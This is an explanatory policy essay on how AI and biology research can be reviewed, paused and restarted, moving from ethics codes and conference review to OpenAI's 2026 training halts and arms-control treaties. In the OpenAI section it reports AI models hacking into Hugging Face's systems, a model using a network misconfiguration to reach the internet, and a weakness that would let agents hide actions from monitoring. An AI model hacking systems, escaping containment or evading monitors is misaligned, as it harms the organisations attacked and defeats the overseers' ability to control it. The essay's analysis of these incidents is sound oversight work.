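A guideline might still work without any institution behind it if reading it changed what people do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing.

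The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Every participant then worked through 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online, and either chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

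The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only during official tests. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of 56 in the control group.

Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them would have written the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories may influence developers more than codes do. That is plausible, but the study did not randomize which students knew about the case, and those who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

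The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than people often assume. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually have missed a change of ten percentage points. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague reminder. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, though some found no effect.

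A later trial supports this result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see or not see a multimedia version of the ACM code, and again found no measurable difference in their answers. They describe this exposure as passive and want more active training to be tested. Both experiments measured what people said they would do after one brief encounter with a code. Neither tested what happens when an employer trains its staff in a code for years and dismisses people who break it.

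*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) looked at finished work instead. About 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores. The experiment randomly varied their incentives, their training data, and their awareness or technical knowledge of AI ethics. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Engineers with better data also tried harder, which accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. A company would probably reduce this kind of harm more by buying better data than by circulating another code of ethics.

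### How a conference reviews a paper

AI researchers are not licensed, but their careers depend on getting papers into a few conferences. This gives the conferences leverage over them, much as Stanford's ethics review gives the university leverage over people who want its grants.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began using ethics review in 2020. Authors had to add a section on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society, though those working on very theoretical topics could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers checked whether the section was adequate, but an inadequate one was not enough on its own to get a paper rejected.

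In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) thought such requirements might help researchers see problems early, but warned that researchers might treat ethics as a box to tick. They cited a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had felt "out of their depth".

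In 2021 NeurIPS moved the question into a checklist, on which authors indicate where their paper discusses its limitations and possible harms. It also expanded its ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) explains how the review worked. An ordinary reviewer who saw a problem ticked a box and chose an area of concern, such as privacy or bias. Software then matched the paper with two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105, many from outside machine learning. The two ethics reviewers joined the discussion with the authors and could ask for anything from an extra paragraph to a new dataset. The conference's chairs decided the few serious cases.

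NeurIPS published a code of ethics in 2023, but its ethics reviewers still only advise. Under this year's rules (NeurIPS, 2026), each reviewer reads up to five papers, mainly during two weeks in July, and only the main programme committee can accept or reject papers. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, which the organisers describe as rare, and in past cases they invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors whose papers are accepted can choose whether to publish their ethics reviews.

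The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology, add a screening step to ethics review. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, anyone who flags a paper must explain why, and the ethics chairs make a first assessment before assigning a full review.

### How many papers were changed or refused

| NeurIPS | Papers submitted | Sent to ethics review | Outcome |
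|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on condition of changes |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on condition of changes |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | |

The review process changed between 2020 and 2021, so the fall in rejections doesn't mean that research became more ethical. In 2020 the organisers sent the ethics advisers only papers with strong technical reviews. In 2021 they sent every flagged paper, because they wanted to teach authors rather than police them. The 2021 row covers only the main track, so it leaves out a paper on datasets that the organisers rejected partly for ethical reasons. All eight papers accepted conditionally that year were published. Many other authors received advice, but they replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews, and no one counted how many papers improved.

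Reviewers also disagreed about which papers to flag. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees to test how consistent its decisions were. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. That overlap is larger than the roughly half a paper expected by chance, but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

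The ethics reviewers also often disagreed. When two of them read the same paper, both found no ethical problem in about 35% of cases, and only one found a problem in another 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they didn't like them. Late in the process, the organisers searched for keywords and found papers that everyone had missed, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

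NeurIPS (2023) reports that the share of papers flagged fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, which its ethics chairs saw as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That reading is generous, because the flags were erratic and the form had changed. From 2023, reviewers in the main track had to name at least one area of concern, whereas in 2022 they had named none for 80 of the 362 papers they flagged. Some may therefore have decided not to report vague worries.

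ACL's filter seems to help. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 391 flagged papers, of which the ethics chairs sent 75 to full review. In the 56 decisions listed, the committee found no issues in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting the other four. The chairs took part in both the screening and these decisions, so the two stages were not independent, but reviewers spent far less of their time on papers with nothing wrong.

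NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions and 5,290 acceptances, but gives no figures for ethics flags. If reviewers had flagged papers at the 2023 main-track rate of 3.2%, about 690 would have needed ethics review. With two readers per paper and five papers per reader, that would have taken about 276 people, and 396 had volunteered in 2023. Finding the papers that need review is harder than finding enough reviewers. A conference could have a language model screen every submission, much as McKee did with published papers, and have people check the ones it picks out.

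The 2025 conference also reversed decisions in 11 cases where a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, under a policy of rejecting such reviewers' own papers. This resembles the professional discipline that Mittelstadt found missing in AI, but it enforces a duty to the conference, not to the public.

### What researchers think

AI researchers seem to like the idea of review before publication. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a strong majority wanted machine learning institutions to review work for potential harms before publishing it. The respondents answered in 2019, before NeurIPS had asked any of them to write an impact statement, so they supported the principle without having experienced that procedure.

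In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked people who work on language technology about deliberate misuse of their research. About 77% called the issue somewhat or very important to their own work, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent it. Among those who did take steps, the most common was to choose topics that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

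These percentages come from the 48 people who finished the survey, out of 256 who opened it, and they probably cared more about misuse than most. Kaffee and colleagues also found that researchers considered misuse mostly while choosing an idea and while writing, and less after submitting the paper. They propose a short misuse checklist that conferences could add to the ones they already use. Researchers would see it while writing, when many are already thinking about misuse, but by then they have usually built the system.

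### After the work, and only if someone publishes

Prunkl and colleagues make the same point about timing when they compare conferences with IRBs, which review a study before it begins. By the time a paper reaches a conference, its authors have collected the data and trained the model. A reviewer can ask them to restrict access to a dataset, but can't obtain consent from the people in it. Many authors also post their papers online before the conference decides, so a rejection may deny them prestige without keeping the work secret.

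SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, faced this problem in 2015. Researchers had studied internet censorship by making thousands of people's browsers test, without their knowledge, whether websites were accessible. After long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a statement about the ethical controversy at the top. Rejecting the paper would not have undone the risk to those people, and computer scientists had not yet agreed whether such a study was acceptable.

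Review before publication suits dangers that come from publication itself. The NeurIPS ethics reviewers found papers describing attacks on AI systems already in public use, whose authors had not properly warned the organisations concerned. A conference can hold back such a paper until somebody fixes the weakness, unless the authors have already put the paper online. It can do much less about a model that is dangerous to train or test.

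Frontier models mostly don't go through this kind of review. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training compute out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The leading companies have since kept their strongest models and much of the research behind them private. The OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face were in an internal test at the time, so reviewers had no paper to flag.

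Secrecy is sometimes responsible, since publishing a method for making a model better at hacking would also help criminals. But a company that keeps such a method private still uses it, and no outside ethics reviewer examines how. Companies could review unpublished work themselves, as many of the researchers in Zhang's survey would presumably want, but their committees would have the same conflict of interest as the internal panels at Microsoft and Google. Making conferences much stricter could backfire, because some companies would probably respond by publishing less. Outsiders would then know less about those companies' models without gaining any say in how they are built.

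## Deciding when review can stop research

Ethics review can replace a pause only if someone has the power to stop work that turns out to be dangerous. No outside ethics reviewer has that power over frontier models. In biology, a pause has usually been a stage in setting up a review system. Several times since 1974, scientists or governments have halted a line of research because nobody had agreed how to review it, and the main halts ended when someone wrote the rules.

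### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in work with animal DNA. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, to write guidelines.

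Nobody could enforce the letter, but academic labs seem to have complied almost completely. The field was small, and the people asking for the halt included its leaders, who were giving up their own experiments.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with containment. Researchers would match their precautions to the estimated danger and continue to postpone the riskiest work. The moratorium had lasted seven months for most of the postponed experiments.

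NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working practices, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks and filtered air. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. The middle level required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment, including work with genes for the deadliest toxins. NIH could withdraw its grants from an institution that broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies.

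A city could also stop the work. In July 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments after Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. A panel of residents, most with no training in biology, heard evidence for months and recommended letting the research proceed with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. This case suggests that Stanford's ethics panel could include members of the public and still be able to judge technical work.

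NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Its evidence included a test in which researchers working under P4 conditions put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

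AI developers will find this relaxation harder to copy. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* was much the same in 1979 as in 1974, so evidence about it stayed valid. Evidence that one AI model is safe to train is much less useful for judging its successor, which may be able to escape the test environment that contained the earlier model.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new properties. The disputed ones make dangerous viruses more contagious or more deadly, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In January 2012, after two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers announced a 60-day halt that ended up lasting a year.

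The US government imposed its own halt in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax and bird flu. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more likely to spread among them through the air. NIH told about 20 existing projects to stop and later exempted roughly half. The halt ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review framework.

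Under that framework, a funding agency referred proposals for work that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus to a department panel, which could advise against funding them. The department kept the panel members' names secret. The panel had few chances to stop research. It saw only a handful of projects in five years, because the agency that wanted to fund the work also decided what to refer.

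A broader policy followed in May 2024, covering more pathogens and requiring universities to screen their own projects. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal money for research with any of seven outcomes if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. A project that might cross the line goes through several steps:

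1. The lead scientist assesses it and attests to the result in writing.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution helps write a full assessment of risks and benefits, and a plan to keep the experiment within the rules.
3. A new independent body reviews both, within 90 days where practicable, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides.

The independent body can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no concern, which addresses the main weakness of the 2017 framework. If a project unexpectedly crosses the threshold for concern, the scientist must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that fails to recognise and report it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

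The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. Officials had until 18 October 2026 to set up the body. The policy gives 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In September, 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis's large share of a list of pandemic risks is surprising, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

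Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told the site that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Both are possible because the policy bans research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" but requires reviewers, in a footnote, to weigh these against medical benefits. Two honest committees could therefore disagree about the same experiment. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports other experts' warning that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

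All the American government's halts and reviews in this field depend on federal funding. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without that funding to follow it, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. A similar system for AI would not cover the frontier labs, which IRBs don't cover either.

### OpenAI's two halts

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then restarted the jobs one by one as it secured them. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that finds and exploits unknown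 flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

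*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, and that the company's own Preparedness Framework had committed it to pause development at the Critical level. A rule written in advance therefore helped stop work at a frontier lab. But OpenAI wrote the rule, tested the model and decided how much to pause. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after the finding, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

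The second halt began after a research model in training used a mistake in the network's settings on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the halt, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

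Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from the rebuilt system and fixed the flaws they found. Outside evaluators had less say in the restart. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

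### Review gates and safety cases

OpenAI has since made reviews that can stop a model's progress a routine part of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

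OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an aspiration. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks each job's authorisation and can cut off its output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room itself fails, all the jobs connected to it stop.

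These are better tools than any biology committee has. A university committee can't freeze an experiment in 35 seconds, and it may not learn for months that a scientist has departed from the plan. The gates also add fixed checkpoints, which China's Measures lack, although committees under the Measures can suspend a project. The approval step is weak because OpenAI approves safety cases written by its own employees.

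| Halt | Who imposed it | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading scientists, by open letter | Two kinds of experiment | 7 months | Agreement on containment at Asilomar |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | US government | Funding for work on three kinds of virus | 38 months | A federal review framework |
| Gain-of-function, from 2025 | US president | Federal funding for "dangerous" work on any pathogen | 16 months by September 2026 | Due to end once guidance and a review body exist |
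| OpenAI, summer 2026 | The company | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | The company's own security work |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The company | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Fixes after internal break-out tests |

OpenAI's halts most resemble the 1974 halt, when the people who stopped the work also wanted to resume it. But Berg and his colleagues came from several rival laboratories, argued about the restart in front of journalists, and handed the rules to a government agency. The 2014 halt gave the public even more to examine, because a federal advisory board debated the question in open meetings and the government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits. When OpenAI announced its first halt, it had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face break-in, so outsiders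 could not tell whether the new safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to its models, code and researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine the monitoring and alignment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors will publish reports, which is an improvement, but the company still decides whether to stop or restart. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over what he counts as 80 incidents of lost control.

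### When rivals want to stop together

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, Siddiqui reports. Berg could organise one with a letter, but companies that sell competing products risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output.

Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous, because that decision belongs to Congress.

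Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety, while Altman said such work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers will probably need more evidence than speeches, because similar public statements don't prove an agreement and companies can legally lobby together for a law that would restrain them all. But even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its safety staff from meeting with rivals.

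A full antitrust exemption could let companies use safety talks to fix prices or keep out smaller competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed such an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let labs share information about incidents and tests, but it would help less with an agreement to stop training, for which a government order is much safer legally. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has asked for mandatory national rules and for shared international standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

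On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A court could order all five companies to stop without their agreement. But a judge would then have to decide what counts as an advanced model and what evidence would lift the order, and a law on business practices offers little help with either.

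### Designing the power to stop

A trigger fixed in advance makes it harder to explain a danger away once money is at stake. OpenAI's hacking threshold worked fairly well in this respect, partly because a finding of "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger it. But it is hard to find something to measure. Pachocki's plan for shared limits relies partly on text-prediction scores, but he concedes that they are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

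No capability score would have revealed the network mistake of 20 September. American biosecurity officials had a similar problem with lists of dangerous pathogens, which miss anything nobody thought to include. They switched to judging each project by its risks, and scientists now complain that they can't predict the decisions. AI rules need both written triggers that always stop work and someone with the authority to stop it for a reason nobody foresaw.

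The person who can stop the research has to be inside the company, because a model could escape before an outside committee could meet. OpenAI's alert system rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Restarting a run is different from stopping one, because there is time to ask an outsider and the company has the strongest reasons to hurry. A sensible rule would let either the company or a regulator stop a run, but require both to agree before it resumes. The company would have to show that it had fixed the cause, and independent testers would have to confirm the fix. METR and Redwood had not confirmed it when OpenAI restarted in October. Regulators tend to be too cautious, because officials get blamed for disasters but rarely for delayed discoveries. They should therefore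 have to give reasons for refusing, and the company should be able to appeal.

The condition for resuming also needs a deadline. The 2025 suspension lasts until officials finish their own paperwork, so scientists with safe projects can do nothing to end it. The Sanders–Casar bill has the same flaw, because a future government could prolong its pause by never staffing the new department. Congress could set a deadline for the department to either publish its rules or publicly request an extension. It could also allow exemptions like those NIH granted after 2014, starting with research on monitoring and containment, which could produce the evidence needed to end the halt.

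## Choosing a weapons treaty as a model and testing whether it fits

A company or government that stops its own research can't make a rival abroad stop too. That requires an agreement between states, and people who want one for AI usually start from a weapons treaty that worked. But many weapons treaties have failed, and the successful ones had advantages that an AI treaty might lack. Anyone who proposes a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI should be able to explain why the original held and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

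### What makes a limit succeed

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to the present in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states did, even without a signed agreement. They argue that success depends on how much states want a limit (desirability) and whether they could make one work (feasibility).

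The desirability of a limit depends on how a weapon's military value compares with what Scharre and Lamberth call its horribleness. A weapon has high value if it wins battles or does something no other weapon can. It is horrible, in this sense, if it causes needless suffering, can't be aimed away from civilians, threatens the political order, or makes a crisis more likely to end in war. Most governments would like to keep a weapon while their enemies give it up, but they accept a limit when they fear the enemy's weapon more than they value their own.

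Feasibility has four parts:

- States must be clear about what the rule forbids. "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule about which gas an army may release, and how.
- They must be able to comply, even in the middle of a war.
- They must be able to find out whether the others are complying, through inspectors, satellites or spies.
- The fewer states whose agreement matters, the better.

Earlier agreements also help. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines probably made it easier to ban cluster munitions in 2008.

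Scharre and Lamberth built on work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts's list of factors includes whether armies already use the weapon widely and whether military hospitals can treat the wounds it causes. Crootof's includes whether the weapon is the only way to achieve some goal. They agree that effectiveness probably matters most.

### The record of past attempts

Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals while nearly every state has given up gas. The reason is that nuclear weapons have a military value no other weapon has. Gas is useful because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks that make it hard to breathe, see and aim, but it rarely decides a war, and an enemy can respond with gas of its own.

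The case histories in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* also suggest that states comply better with a complete ban on a weapon than with a rule about how to use it. Submarine warfare is the clearest example. Under the old law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and see its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the crew. Germany mostly followed the rule at the start of the First World War, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on or ram submarines. By 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning.

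The naval powers reaffirmed the rule in 1930 and again in 1936. Hitler ordered his submarines to obey it on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but he began relaxing the order within weeks. The United States abandoned the rule hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule was clear enough, but it put whoever obeyed it in danger. An AI treaty could repeat this mistake, for example by requiring a human to approve every defensive move in a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds.

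Rules on landmines failed too. A 1980 protocol let armies keep using mines if they marked the minefields or otherwise protected civilians. Many armies did neither, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries.

Complicated rules have worked in some treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Only two parties had to agree, and the treaties limited what each could build or deploy in peacetime, when neither was fighting for survival. An AI agreement that mainly bound the United States and China might share both advantages.

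Whether a treaty is legally binding seems to make little difference to whether states comply. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, and fear that the other side will do the same usually restrains them. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate. Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people, who could not retaliate either.

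These conclusions need some caution because the researchers judged how useful each weapon was after they knew what had happened to it. That makes it easy to decide that an abandoned weapon had never been worth much. The finding about complete bans has a similar flaw, since governments are more willing to ban a weapon outright when they can do without it, and the simplest rules may therefore have covered the easiest cases. We can use the test to identify proposals that lack everything that helped earlier treaties, but not to establish that a proposal with those advantages will succeed.

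### Telling military and civilian versions apart

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology "dual use" explains little about whether states can control it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe break the problem into two questions. Daley (2026) applies their work to AI in *Proving the Negative*.

Their first variable is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two versions are harder to tell apart.

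The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors will learn about things the treaty doesn't cover. A nuclear plant is separate from most of a country's military and industry, so an inspector who visits one learns little about the country's tanks or car factories. But an inspector in a big data centre might see commercial secrets and intelligence work on the same machines.

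Together, the variables produce four situations. If a technology is easy to distinguish and has few uses, states can monitor it easily, as with long-range missiles in silos. If it is hard to distinguish but has few uses, as with nuclear material, states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. If it is easy to distinguish and widely used, as with warships, states can monitor it from a distance. The worst combination is a technology that is hard to distinguish and widely used, because states then need close inspections but can't tolerate them.

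Technologies can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flight. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspectors. With satellites, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to wreck it. Repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

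Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst group. Daley is more hopeful about the computing used to train frontier models, which he places between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is easy to find because it needs power, cooling and a great deal of networking equipment. But its use is hard to establish, since the same cluster can serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

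What a treaty covers is therefore crucial. Vaynman and Volpe are probably right about AI software in general, but a treaty doesn't have to cover all of it.

### Do treaties change what states do?

A treaty can have a perfect record because it restrains its members or because only harmless states joined. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas many people around 1970 expected 25 to 30 within a few decades. But those predictions may have been wrong, and a country that never wanted nuclear weapons gave up nothing by signing.

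Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations with statistics. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu published the best-known attempt to do better. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in each year, given what was known about the country. They then matched members with non-members that looked very similar in their model and compared the two groups. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

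Matching can only account for what researchers can measure. Suppose two countries have similar economies, enemies and alliances, but the leader of one privately wants a bomb and therefore stays out of the treaty. A difference caused by the leader's ambition would then look like an effect of the treaty. Governments also hide such ambitions, so historians can't always tell when a weapons programme began. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

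In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of how states broke the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that treaties often helped enemies agree on what restraint meant, but when one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably keeps some states from pursuing nuclear weapons, though nobody knows how many. Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is exactly right, it would not apply to an AI treaty that was only a promise, because members of the nuclear treaty accept inspections, get help with civilian nuclear power and risk sanctions if they cheat. The selection problem could be worse for AI because so few countries can train frontier models. If the United States and China signed a limit only after both had lost interest in racing, the treaty would appear to work even though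 it restrained nobody. If one of them stayed out, compliance by a hundred other members would matter very little.

### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of early action on AI often cite the ban on blinding lasers, because states agreed to it before any army had used such weapons widely. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and by the 1980s engineers could also build portable ones that would permanently blind a soldier from far away.

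Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study it. The Red Cross argued that blinding differed from most wounds because it would be permanent and doctors could do almost nothing for the victims. By 1995, a Chinese arms company was advertising a laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was developing one that a soldier could mount on a rifle. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes. That September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently.

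In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted Protocol IV. It forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed", as their only combat function or one of several, to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". Vision through ordinary glasses counts as unenhanced, but vision through binoculars does not. The protocol also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. It took effect in 1998, and the United States joined in 2009.

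The drafters didn't forbid states to develop or stockpile blinding lasers, and they didn't provide for inspections. They also set no limit on a laser's power; new technology could have made such a limit obsolete. Armies may still use lasers to find targets, even if a laser accidentally blinds someone, and may use "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily.

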